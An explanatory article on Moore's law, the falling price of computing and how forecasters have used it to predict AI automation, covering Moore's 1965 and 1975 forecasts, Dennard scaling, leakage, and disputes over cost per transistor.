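# Moore's law, the price of computing, and forecasts of automation

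## From cheaper computing to automated work

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, put the interval at one year. He lengthened it to two years in 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. People later used the name more loosely for the falling price of computing, and then used that trend to predict when machines would do paid work.

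The prediction rests on two assumptions: the price of computing falls by the same fraction every year, and what a machine can do depends on how much computing it has. Anyone who knows how much computing a kind of work requires can then use the price curve to find the date when that much computing will cost less than a worker. Forecasters need no theory of intelligence and no guess about particular inventions to make this argument, which is much of its appeal.

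Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made forecasts this way for decades. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his own account of them, he recalls estimating that a human brain does the equivalent of 10 trillion computer operations a second, and then plotting the historical fall in the cost of computing. From the plot, he predicted that a $10,000 machine would have that much power by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) explained that he used hardware as his guide because the performance of AI machines had tended to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers.

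Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, estimated when an AI would compete with a human paid $100 an hour. She used three estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the computing needed to run a human brain: 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations a second. At 2015 prices, that much computing cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. The price of computing was falling roughly tenfold every four years. The lowest price would have to fall a thousandfold to reach $100 an hour, which would take three tenfold drops, or 12 years; the other two would take 28 and 40 years. On these figures, AI would become competitive between 2027 and 2055.

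Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which works out at about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, gives a very different answer. At the prices in AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, that much computing cost about $3 an hour, already far below most skilled wages. The article concluded that if the estimate was right and hardware mattered a lot more than software, "we would already be in the ...". No such revolution was under way, so either Moravec's estimate was too low or computing power was not enough by itself.

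Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a well-known popular version of this argument in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. For decades, he wrote, chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. He expected AI to spread a similar decline in prices through the economy, because labour is the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain. Once AI is powerful enough to do the work, he argued, the price of many kinds of labour will fall toward zero, and the price of goods will follow. His example is a house that robots build on land the owner already has, using solar power and materials from the site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would fall too if other robots made them. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. His rough timeline had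 programs reading legal documents and giving medical advice within five years, doing assembly-line work within the next decade, and doing almost everything else in the decades after that.

The two-year figure comes from chips, and applying it to everything else is a hope. Altman pointed out that housing, healthcare and higher education had become much more expensive in the US over the same decades in which televisions and computers became cheaper. He still compares workers with hardware, though. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted him on what happens to the balance between labour and capital if it becomes hard, in many current jobs, to "outwork a GPU".

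### The links in the chain

The argument that cheaper computing leads to automated work links six quantities: components per chip, operations per dollar, the amount of computing used, what computers can do, the cost of a finished task relative to a worker's wage, and the share of work automated. Each step from one quantity to the next needs its own evidence, though the argument treats all six as one curve. The steps also proceed at different rates, and any of them can slow down or speed up while the others continue as before.

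Components matter because they perform calculations, which are usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (*Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions for the EU's AI Act, defines it more broadly as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers.) FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed in operations per second. Older writing often uses "FLOPS" for the speed, which readers easily confuse with FLOP.

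Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Their advantage over a traditional processor is that they can perform many calculations at the same time, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress. A chip's price-performance is its speed divided by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. The measure leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, which a buyer also pays for.

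Price-performance does not have to grow at the same rate as the number of components on a chip, because it also depends on how well designers use the components and what sellers charge. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that operations per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, somewhat slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

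The amount of computing AI developers use depends on how much they spend as well as how much they get for each dollar. They use it for training, in which a model learns from massive datasets to recognise patterns and make predictions, and for inference, in which the trained model does a task. Training compute is the total number of operations that training takes. Inference adds to the computing bill each time the model is used. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to finish a run of that size, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

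For cheaper computing to lead to automated work, more computing must also make AI more capable. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computation had been the most effective by a large margin across 70 years of AI research. He credited the exponentially falling cost of computation. In a 2025 post reported by PC Gamer, Altman proposed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, and exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in ability. More computing can now also improve a model's results after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large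 gains on complex reasoning problems from letting a model use more computing while it works out an answer. This extra computing also raises the cost of each task.

In this literature, a task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can complete, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The US Department of Labor's occupational database lists 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations, or about 18 per occupation. Computing is only part of the cost of having a machine do a task. If a person paid $60 an hour must spend ten minutes checking each result, the checking costs $10, and better chips cannot bring the total cost of the task below that. Reducing it further would require a more reliable machine or a quicker way to check its results.

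How much work is automated depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes models in which an "automation index", the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do, rises over time with computing power and AI capabilities. Full automation arrives within 20 years in one scenario and within 5 in another. The main difference is the assumed distribution of complexity across human work, and chip prices don't measure that distribution.

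### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Forecasters state the speed of exponential growth either as a yearly percentage or as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Growth of 37% a year means a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.315, or 2.2 years. Growth of 49% a year means 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. The same formula gives the time for prices to halve, but the annual percentages differ. When performance per dollar rises 49% in a year, the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by 33%, since 1 / 1.49 is 0.67. That price halves in the same 1.7 years.

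Small differences in how fast computing gets cheaper can shift the forecast date by years. If a machine now costs C an hour, a worker costs W, and the price of computing halves every T years, the machine's cost falls to the worker's wage after T × log₂(C/W) years. Grace's thousandfold gap takes about ten halvings to close, which is 12 years at the rate she used, about 17 years at 49% a year, and about 22 years at 37%. If the estimate of the computing needed is off by a factor of ten, the date moves by another six or seven years at the two slower rates.

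Charts of these trends almost always use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten (one order of magnitude). A quantity growing exponentially at an annual rate g appears as a straight line with a slope of log₁₀(1 + g) orders of magnitude per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives several of the current rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured the price of AI itself in *The Price of Progress* (2025), as the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests with leading models.

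| Quantity | Change per year | Time to double (or halve) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, Moore's 1965 rate | 2× | 1 year | 0.30 |
| Components per chip, Moore's 1975 rate | 1.41× | 2 years | 0.15 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Cost of training leading models (Epoch AI) | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
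| Price of a given test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | falls 5× to 10× | 3.6 to 5.2 months | 0.70 to 1.0 |

Training compute is money spent times operations per dollar, so the growth rates of the two add on a logarithmic scale. Adding 0.54 for spending and 0.17 for operations per dollar gives 0.71, close to the 0.70 in the table. The match is rough because the rates cover different periods, but it is clear enough that most of the growth in training compute has come from bigger budgets, which Moore's law does not describe and which investors can stop funding at any time.

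AI companies like to compare the last row of the table with Moore's law. In a February 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which he called "unbelievably stronger" than a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, Grace's thousandfold gap would close in three years instead of 17. But a model that reaches a given test score cannot necessarily complete a piece of work, and the price has fallen partly because of better methods, so it may not keep falling at the pace set by chips.

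### Feasible, cost-effective and adopted

"Automated" can mean several things, and forecasts often switch between these meanings. Automating a task is technically feasible when a machine can do it to the required standard. It is cost-effective when the machine costs less than a worker, including the cost of set-up, checking and correction. It is adopted when firms have handed the work over to the machine. More training compute mostly increases the number of tasks that machines can do, and cheaper inference increases the number they can do cost-effectively. Adoption also depends on things that have little to do with computing.

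Automation can be technically feasible but far from cost-effective. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) examines visual tasks such as inspecting images. Raising a system's accuracy from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than making it good, so a firm often does best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Li and colleagues estimate that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for only about 11% of the pay for tasks exposed to computer vision. That share rises sharply if many firms use one system and split its fixed costs. When AI agents are scarce, using one for a job also means losing what it could have produced elsewhere, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) treats this lost output as a reason for firms to automate less than they could.

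Firms take time to automate the tasks that machines can do. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models the share of tasks automated as the share that machines can technically do multiplied by the fraction of those tasks that firms have automated. That fraction follows an S-shaped curve, held back by verification, liability and the work of fitting a new system into an organisation. If machines can do 40% of tasks and firms have automated a quarter of those, the automated share is 10%, and better chips alone will not change the fraction that firms have automated. Use of AI also varies between places. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

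The most quoted automation forecast of the last decade is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. The estimate grew out of the judgements of a small panel of machine learning experts about which of 70 jobs were "completely automatable", so it concerns feasibility. Reading it as a forecast of jobs lost requires the further assumption that firms will adopt the technology quickly and efficiently, which *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) singles out as the most questionable step. A chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has succeeded Moore's curve in public debate and can be misread in the same way. It shows the length of task a model can complete, but The Indian Express cautioned that it covers programming and AI research and does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

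## What Moore's law measured

The first version of Moore's law was a forecast about manufacturing cost. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many electronic components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on a single piece of silicon. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that in the mid-1960s a chip cost much more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and that the military was the main buyer. When *Electronics* magazine asked him to predict the next ten years of the components industry, Moore (1965) replied in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics. He supported this with an estimate of how many components the cheapest chips would hold.

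### The cheapest size of chip

The silicon and packaging for a chip cost nearly the same whether it holds five components or ten, so going from five to ten nearly halves the cost of each component. But each added component can fail, and a single fault can ruin the whole chip. As chips get more crowded, the yield (the share of chips that work) drops, and the maker has to recover the cost of the bad chips from the good ones. Cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve, falling to a minimum and then climbing steeply.

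A simple model, which is not Moore's own, shows what sets the position of the minimum. Suppose that every chip costs F to make and holds N components, and that each component works with probability q, independently of the others. A fraction q^N of the chips will work, so the cost per component in a working chip is

c(N) = F / (N × q^N)

The cost per component is lowest when the number of components on a chip is N = −1 / ln q, where q is the chance that a component works. This number is close to one divided by the chance that a component fails. If one component in 50 fails, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with about 50 components. For it to be lowest at 65,000 components, only one in 65,000 can fail. In this model, the failure rate must halve each year for the lowest-cost number of components to double each year.

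Critics of integrated circuits made a pessimistic version of the same calculation. Factories at the time made single transistors with yields of 10 to 20%, Moore recalled in 2006, and the critics raised 0.2 to the eighth power to get the yield of an eight-transistor chip, about three in a million. With failures that common, the model puts the cheapest chip size below one component, so combining transistors would never save money. Moore replied in 1965 that ordinary chips already had yields comparable to those of single devices, and that raising them further needed only engineering effort.

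Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. He later put the number for 1962 at about ten (*Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, 1995). By 1970 he expected it to be about 1,000, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. Such a chip would hold 20 times as many components as the 1965 one and cost about twice as much.

Moore based his forecast for 1975 on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, starting with a 1959 transistor, which counts as one component, or 2⁰. According to the Computer History Museum, he drew the line in an internal paper through five points from 1959 to 1964. In his later accounts, the last point is from 1965 and represents a laboratory device with about 60 components, close to 2⁶, that Fairchild had not yet put on sale. Doubling every year from 1959 gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, components in 1975, which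 Moore rounded to 65,000. The same line gives about 2,000 components for 1970, twice the number he had read off his cost curves. He later said he had never expected the extrapolation to be precise.

Moore thought the industry could fit 65,000 components on a chip without making them smaller. Factories could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or a quarter of a million per square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch if designers wasted no space. Factories still had to get better at making that many at once without a fatal fault.

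Moore's doubling described the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. He did not give a rate for increases in speed. In a passage on heat, he noted that smaller structures could run faster on the same power per unit of area, but his forecast did not depend on this. Engineers later developed the relationship into Dennard scaling.

The count also did not measure how useful the chips were. Mollick (2006) points out in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore's later graph has a gap between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find products from those years that came close to the maximum complexity possible. Factories could make more complex chips than designers were designing, so chips from the missing years would have fallen below the line. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore in 1968, reprinted the graph in two popular articles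 in 1977 without explaining how Moore had chosen the points. Mollick argues that the idea of an unbroken, universal law comes largely from those articles.

### The 1975 revision

Ten years after the forecast, the most complex chip on Moore's graph was a memory with about 32,000 components, one doubling short of the forecast. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) looked for the sources of the growth by splitting the 65,000-fold increase that yearly doubling implies for 1959 to 1975 into three factors. Because the factors multiply, their doublings add up.

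| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20× | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32× | 5.0 |
| Cleverer devices and circuits | about 100× | 6.7 |
| All together | about 65,000× | 16 |

Chips could grow because manufacturers had reduced the number of defects per unit area of silicon. Lines had also narrowed, from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and the number of components per unit area increased with the inverse square of line width. Cleverness, the largest factor, meant using more of the surface for components and less for wiring and the barriers that isolate components.

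Moore expected the first two factors to continue as before. Defects could become rarer still, and 5 micrometres was far above any physical limit. But he expected cleverness to contribute less. The 1975 memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores data as packets of charge in cells that sit side by side with no electrical contacts between them. It had almost no empty space left to remove, and Moore thought better design could add at most another factor of four.

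Without the contribution from cleverness, the table gives 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore thought the data were too rough for that much precision, so he rounded the share of progress from larger chips and finer lines down from nearly 60% to half, and forecast a doubling every two years. The unrounded figure proved more accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reported in October 2005 that the doubling time since 1975 had averaged 21 months, or 1.75 years. According to the Computer History Museum, the forecast was also slower because Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, whose components were less densely packed than those of memory chips.

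Moore got the date of the slowdown wrong because, he said in 1995, he had been misled by "too much information". He knew that Intel was developing larger CCD memories, so he expected yearly doubling to continue until about 1980. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from the packaging could erase stored bits, and that CCDs were especially vulnerable. Intel never sold the larger memories, and the slowdown started immediately.

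### Where the 18 months came from

Moore denied ever having said that the doubling took 18 months, though many people know his law in that form. He did so in a 1997 interview with Gibbs (*Gordon E. Moore*) and again in a 2003 conference speech (*Keynote Transcript*). In the speech, he traced the number to his Intel colleague Dave House, who had converted the growth in components into growth in processor performance and decided that performance rose somewhat faster. Moore told Engineer Live that House probably deserved the credit for this "law" of computing power.

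Moore's doubling of transistor counts every 24 months is growth of 41% a year, and House's doubling of performance every 18 months is growth of 59%. For both to hold, performance per transistor had to rise by about 12% a year, through faster switching or better processor design. Moore checked Intel's processors from 1971 to 2003 and found that performance doubled about every 20 months, close to House's figure.

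Some technical histories include 18 months among the doubling times for transistor counts. In *45-year CPU evolution*, Etiemble (2018) describes the doubling time as lengthening from 12 months to 18 and then to 24, but Moore never proposed the 18-month figure. The confusion matters for long forecasts because, over 20 years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by about 1,000, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 10,000. Performance and transistor counts still grow at different rates. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026) found that performance doubled every 1.43 or 1.67 years, depending on the number format.

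### The record after 1975

For about 30 years, the forecast of a doubling every two years was, if anything, slightly pessimistic. Jonathan Koomey (2011) gave a doubling time of about 1.8 years for the number of transistors on microprocessors between 1971 and 2006. The Computer History Museum's *2015* extends the period to 2015 and gives a doubling time of two years. It compares Intel's 4004 processor, which had 2,300 transistors, with an Nvidia Titan, which had 8 billion. The Titan is a GPU, so the two chips are of different types.

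Intel acknowledged a slowdown in July 2015, when its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the company's last two changes of manufacturing technology had taken closer to two and a half years than two. At the end of 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said that the golden age of Moore's law was over and put the doubling time closer to three years, according to *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, on the Bulgarian news site Money.bg. Both figures are rough, and Krzanich's describes the interval between generations of manufacturing technology, which is a good guide to the doubling time only if each generation doubles the number of transistors in a given area.

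| Period | What doubled | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1965 | Components on the cheapest chips | 1 year | Moore |
| 1965–1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 13 months | Los Angeles Times |
| 1975–2005 | Components per chip | 21 months | Los Angeles Times |
| 1971–2006 | Transistors per microprocessor | 1.8 years | Koomey |
| 1971–2015 | Transistors on the largest processors | 2 years | Computer History Museum |
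| 2015 | Intel's manufacturing generations | about 2.5 years | Krzanich |
| 2023 | Gelsinger's estimate of the current pace | about 3 years | Money.bg |

Observers of the same period have disagreed about whether there was a slowdown. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* updated a widely used chart in 2018 and concluded that transistor counts still followed the exponential line. But Intel had stopped publishing its counts, so the new points came from AMD and IBM, and the largest was an AMD Epyc processor with 19 billion transistors. Slides by the computer scientist John Hennessy (2020) showed a tenfold gap between Intel's processors and Moore's law. That is 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years of progress at one doubling every two years. Both could be right about the chips they examined, since the leading manufacturer can fall behind while another company takes the record.

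A larger and more consistent set of chips helps to settle this. Koomey and his colleague Zachary Schmidt began collecting data on old CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose processors in computers) in about 2021, and later worked with Neil Thompson's group at MIT. MIT released the resulting Processor Database on 17 November 2026 (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). It is open to the public and covers both CPUs and GPUs.

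In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plotted the number of transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 beside a line that doubles every two years. He concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing", but did not give a new doubling time there. His graph uses the geometric mean of transistor counts for each year's chips, so it follows the typical CPU, whereas Moore followed the most complex chips that were still economical. The typical chip can fall behind the most complex ones if manufacturers sell more small, cheap models.

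Koomey also fitted a single trend line to all 50 years. Its slope is a long-run average, so a recent change affects it little. If a count doubles every two years for 40 years and then every three years for another ten, the average doubling time over all 50 years is only 2.1 years. Detecting a slowdown therefore requires comparing the recent yearly means with the trend line.

Short periods can mislead too, because progress is uneven. The study of chip density reposted in *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* (2022) identifies six waves, in each of which density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. A tenfold rise in six years is a doubling every 1.8 years, or every 2.7 years if three flat years are included. An analyst who measures only part of a wave could therefore conclude either that Moore's law is holding or that it has ended, depending on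 the part.

### Transistors per chip, per area and per package

A chip can hold more transistors if the transistors are smaller or the chip is bigger. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, argues for counting transistors per unit of area rather than per chip, because chips have grown over the decades and some products combine several pieces of silicon. On this view, much of any apparent growth beyond Moore's law comes from using more silicon rather than from fitting more transistors into the same area.

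Density grew at a different pace from the count per chip. Moore's 65,000-fold increase in the count between 1959 and 1975 came with a 20-fold growth in chip area, so density rose 3,250-fold, doubling every 1.4 years instead of every year. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick calculated a density doubling time of about 26 months. The pace then picked up. Moore said in 2003 that new manufacturing generations, each of which doubled density, had started to arrive every two years instead of every three. DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, an article on the industry roadmap of the Belgian chip research centre imec, reports that the density of logic chips grew about 50% a year between 1998 and 2010, doubling every 1.7 years, and much more slowly afterwards. Memory and logic are different products, so these rates do not form one continuous series, but they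 suggest that density growth slowed, sped up and slowed again while the count per chip kept doubling about every two years.

Manufacturers' process names don't indicate density. Names such as "1 nm" once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but DonanımHaber describes them as marketing labels for generations, and moving to the next name no longer guarantees twice the density.

Counting is harder still when one product contains several dies, the separate pieces of silicon that a manufacturer cuts from a wafer. Intel's Pentium Pro combined dies in one package in 1995, according to SemiAnalysis, and large processors now routinely do the same. The encyclopaedia article *Transistor count* lists AMD's Epyc Rome as the record microprocessor of 2019, with 39.54 billion transistors on eight dies in one package. An even split would put about 5 billion on each die. Whether "chip" means the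 package or the die therefore changes the count by three doublings, or six years of progress at the two-year rate.

Manufacturers have a good reason to divide a processor in this way, because smaller dies have higher yields. In the simple model of cost per component, only 0.03% of dies with eight times the cheapest number of components would work. For dies of the cheapest size, the share would be 37%, and the manufacturer could test them and discard the faulty ones before joining the rest. Moore had allowed for something similar in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove more economical to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts. A record that counts whole packages therefore includes progress in joining dies as well as in making them.

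Stacking dies also makes density ambiguous. Intel's Xeon 6+ server processor has 12 computing dies on top of three base dies, plus two for input and output, all made with a total of three generations of manufacturing technology (TweakTown, 2026). Dividing its transistor count by the area the stacked dies cover gives a higher density than dividing it by the total area of silicon, and neither figure describes any one of the three technologies. This ambiguity will grow if imec's roadmap is right. DonanımHaber reports that finer wiring alone could raise density about 3.2-fold over the coming generations, and that reaching 10 to 12 times today's density would also require stacking transistors and redesigning circuits around them.

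Moore originally asked how much a working component costs. That cost can be calculated for a single die, a package or a stack, as long as it includes the cost of joining the parts. But the calculation requires manufacturing costs and yields, which chipmakers mostly keep secret. They do choose to publish some transistor counts, which anyone can plot.

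## Why the doubling held and then slowed

Moore's law held mainly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. For decades, smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster and used less power, so shrinking them improved nearly every quantity that forecasters plotted. Later, shrinking transistors no longer reliably brought all these benefits. Clock rates stalled around 2004, and from about 2012 chipmakers began to disagree about whether transistors were still getting cheaper.

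### Dennard scaling

Modern chips use a kind of transistor called a MOSFET, which works as a switch. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, when the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, rises above a threshold. A thin insulator separates the gate from the silicon channel that carries the current.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) worked out how to shrink a transistor without spoiling it. Their method divides every voltage and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor k. It also multiplies by k the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. Because voltage and distance shrink by the same proportion, the electric field inside the transistor keeps its strength, and the charges cross the shorter channel at the same speed.

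| Quantity | Reason | Multiplied by | If k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths and voltage V | the designer's choice | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Current I | same current per unit of width, smaller width | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Capacitance C | area falls by k², but the insulator is thinner by k | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Switching delay, VC/I | follows from the rows above | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Power per circuit, VI | follows from the rows above | 1/k² | 0.5 |
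| Area per circuit | length times width | 1/k² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit area | power and area fall equally | 1 | 1 |

A typical new manufacturing generation, or node, cut lengths by 30%, which makes k about 1.4. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and each can switch about 40% faster. Together they can do 2.8 times as many switching operations a second without using more power or giving off more heat. The IBM team tested the rule by building transistors at k = 5, with insulators 20 nanometres thick instead of 100. After they rescaled voltage and current by five, the small device's measured curves looked much like the large one's.

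Chipmakers followed the rule loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) shows that the supply voltage of microprocessors stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while transistor lengths shrank fourfold. Chipmakers could keep the voltage high because they had just switched to a circuit design, CMOS, that cut a processor's power about tenfold. After the mid-1990s, voltage did fall in step with size. But designers were also doubling clock rates each generation, although faster transistors alone would have raised them only about 1.4 times. Power density rose about thirtyfold, so chips were already hot when the rule failed.

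### Leakage

Dennard and his colleagues had identified the flaw in 1974. A transistor still leaks a small current below its threshold voltage, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. The rate of growth depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't slow it. Figures from Horowitz and colleagues imply that leakage rises about tenfold for every 80 millivolts taken off the threshold. Halving a threshold of 0.4 volts would therefore raise leakage about 300-fold.

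While thresholds were high, designers could ignore leakage and keep dividing the threshold voltage by k. By the early 2000s leakage consumed a noticeable share of a chip's power, and they had to stop. Supply voltage then largely stopped falling too, because a transistor needs a supply well above its threshold to switch quickly. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre node on. They add that designers of fast chips accept leakage deliberately, because a higher threshold would require a higher supply voltage. For a given speed, total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes a second limit, the thickness of the gate insulator, which led to a redesign in 2007.

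The energy a transistor uses to switch once is proportional to CV², where C is capacitance and V is voltage. If V is fixed, a case that Dennard, Cai and Kumar considered in a later review, shrinking the transistor's dimensions by a factor of k reduces this energy only by a factor of k, while k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. Power density therefore rises by a factor of k at an unchanged clock rate, and by k² if the clock rate also rises by a factor of k. With k at 1.4, heat per unit area rises 40% per generation at an unchanged clock rate and about doubles with the faster clock.

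Chip designers stopped trying to raise clock speeds. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2020) dates the stall in clock speeds to 2003–2004. Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year on standard integer benchmarks between 1995 and 2000, by about a third a year from then until 2004, and by 17% a year between 2005 and 2016. The time performance took to double rose from 1.5 years in the first period to 4.4 in the last. These benchmarks run one program at a time, so they miss most of the benefit of putting multiple cores on a chip, which the industry turned to next.

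### What replaced faster clocks

Transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper after 2004, and manufacturers spent the extra ones on several processors, or cores, per chip. Two cores at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed for less energy, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. The catch is that someone has to divide the work between them. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

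1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 95% of the work can be done in parallel, eight cores make it 5.9 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster. AI is unusually well suited to parallel computing because most of it consists of large numbers of independent multiplications and additions. But heat limits parallel chips too. Researchers cited by Flamm projected that by 2018 a chip might have to keep up to half its cores switched off at any time, which is known as dark silicon.

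Specialised chips save energy by reducing the overhead of handling instructions. By one widely used set of estimates, a general-purpose processor uses 20 to 40 picojoules to handle an instruction and 1.1 picojoules to perform a 16-bit multiplication. A chip that issues one instruction for thousands of multiplications avoids nearly all the overhead, which could reduce the energy per multiplication by a factor of about 19 to 37. Designers can make this saving only once, because almost no overhead remains afterwards. Control circuits take up about 2% of the area of Google's second-generation AI chip, compared with 30% of an Intel processor core.

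The gains from lower-precision arithmetic have an even clearer limit. A 32-bit multiplication takes about 3.7 picojoules, more than three times as much as a 16-bit one, and AI models work well with less precise numbers. Chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Two more halvings would reduce each number to a single bit, and accuracy may suffer long before that. Extrapolating a performance trend from these years therefore assumes savings that cannot continue at the same rate.

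Stacking and packaging have no such fixed limit. Placing memory in layers beside the processor shortens the distance data travels. This saves a lot of energy, because fetching a number from ordinary off-chip memory takes over a thousand times the energy of multiplying it. Manufacturers can add more layers later, but each layer requires more silicon and can fail. If 98% of layers work and a stack needs 12, only 78% of stacks will work. Heat from the inner layers also has to escape through the outer ones.

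### Cost per transistor

Chipmakers process silicon in round wafers, each of which yields many chips. Flamm writes the cost of a transistor as a product:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost per unit area of good silicon, meaning silicon in chips that work, multiplied by the area per transistor. The first factor therefore depends on yield. A new node that cuts lengths by 30% halves the second. If the first stays constant, the cost of a transistor falls 21% a year when nodes arrive every three years, and 29% a year when they arrive every two.

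The first factor stayed roughly constant for a long time. Each node needed more expensive processing, but yields improved and the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost over more chips. The last such move, to wafers 300 millimetres across, came around 2002. Intel had expected to use 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre node, but it reached that node in 2012 without them.

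Intel told investors in 2015 that its costs were still falling. By its figures, processing cost per unit area rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014 while area per transistor fell about 25-fold, so cost per transistor fell 89%, or 17% a year. Flamm is wary of these numbers because the area shrank by the same 38% at each of five consecutive nodes, which looks more like a trend line than measurements.

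Companies that design chips and pay others to make them had a different experience. Several complained publicly that transistors had become more expensive at the 20- and 22-nanometre nodes, and Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for their graphics chips. Some of this difference is a matter of accounting, because a design firm also has to recover fixed costs. The cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014, according to an industry estimate that Flamm cites. Memory prices, which are easier to observe, also point to a slowdown. The Bank of Korea's index of export prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose 2% a year until 2016.

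Estimates for later nodes conflict more sharply. Or-Bach, who heads a company that develops 3D chips and so has a stake in the question, argued in 2014 that transistor costs had stopped falling at 28 nanometres. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference that they had been flat since that node. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reported that Shah's figures showed an increase since 2012. The website Live in the Future combined reported wafer prices with published densities and estimated that the cost fell at every node down to 3 nanometres. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, models the cost of large AI chips and describes it as roughly flat at first, then rising steeply.

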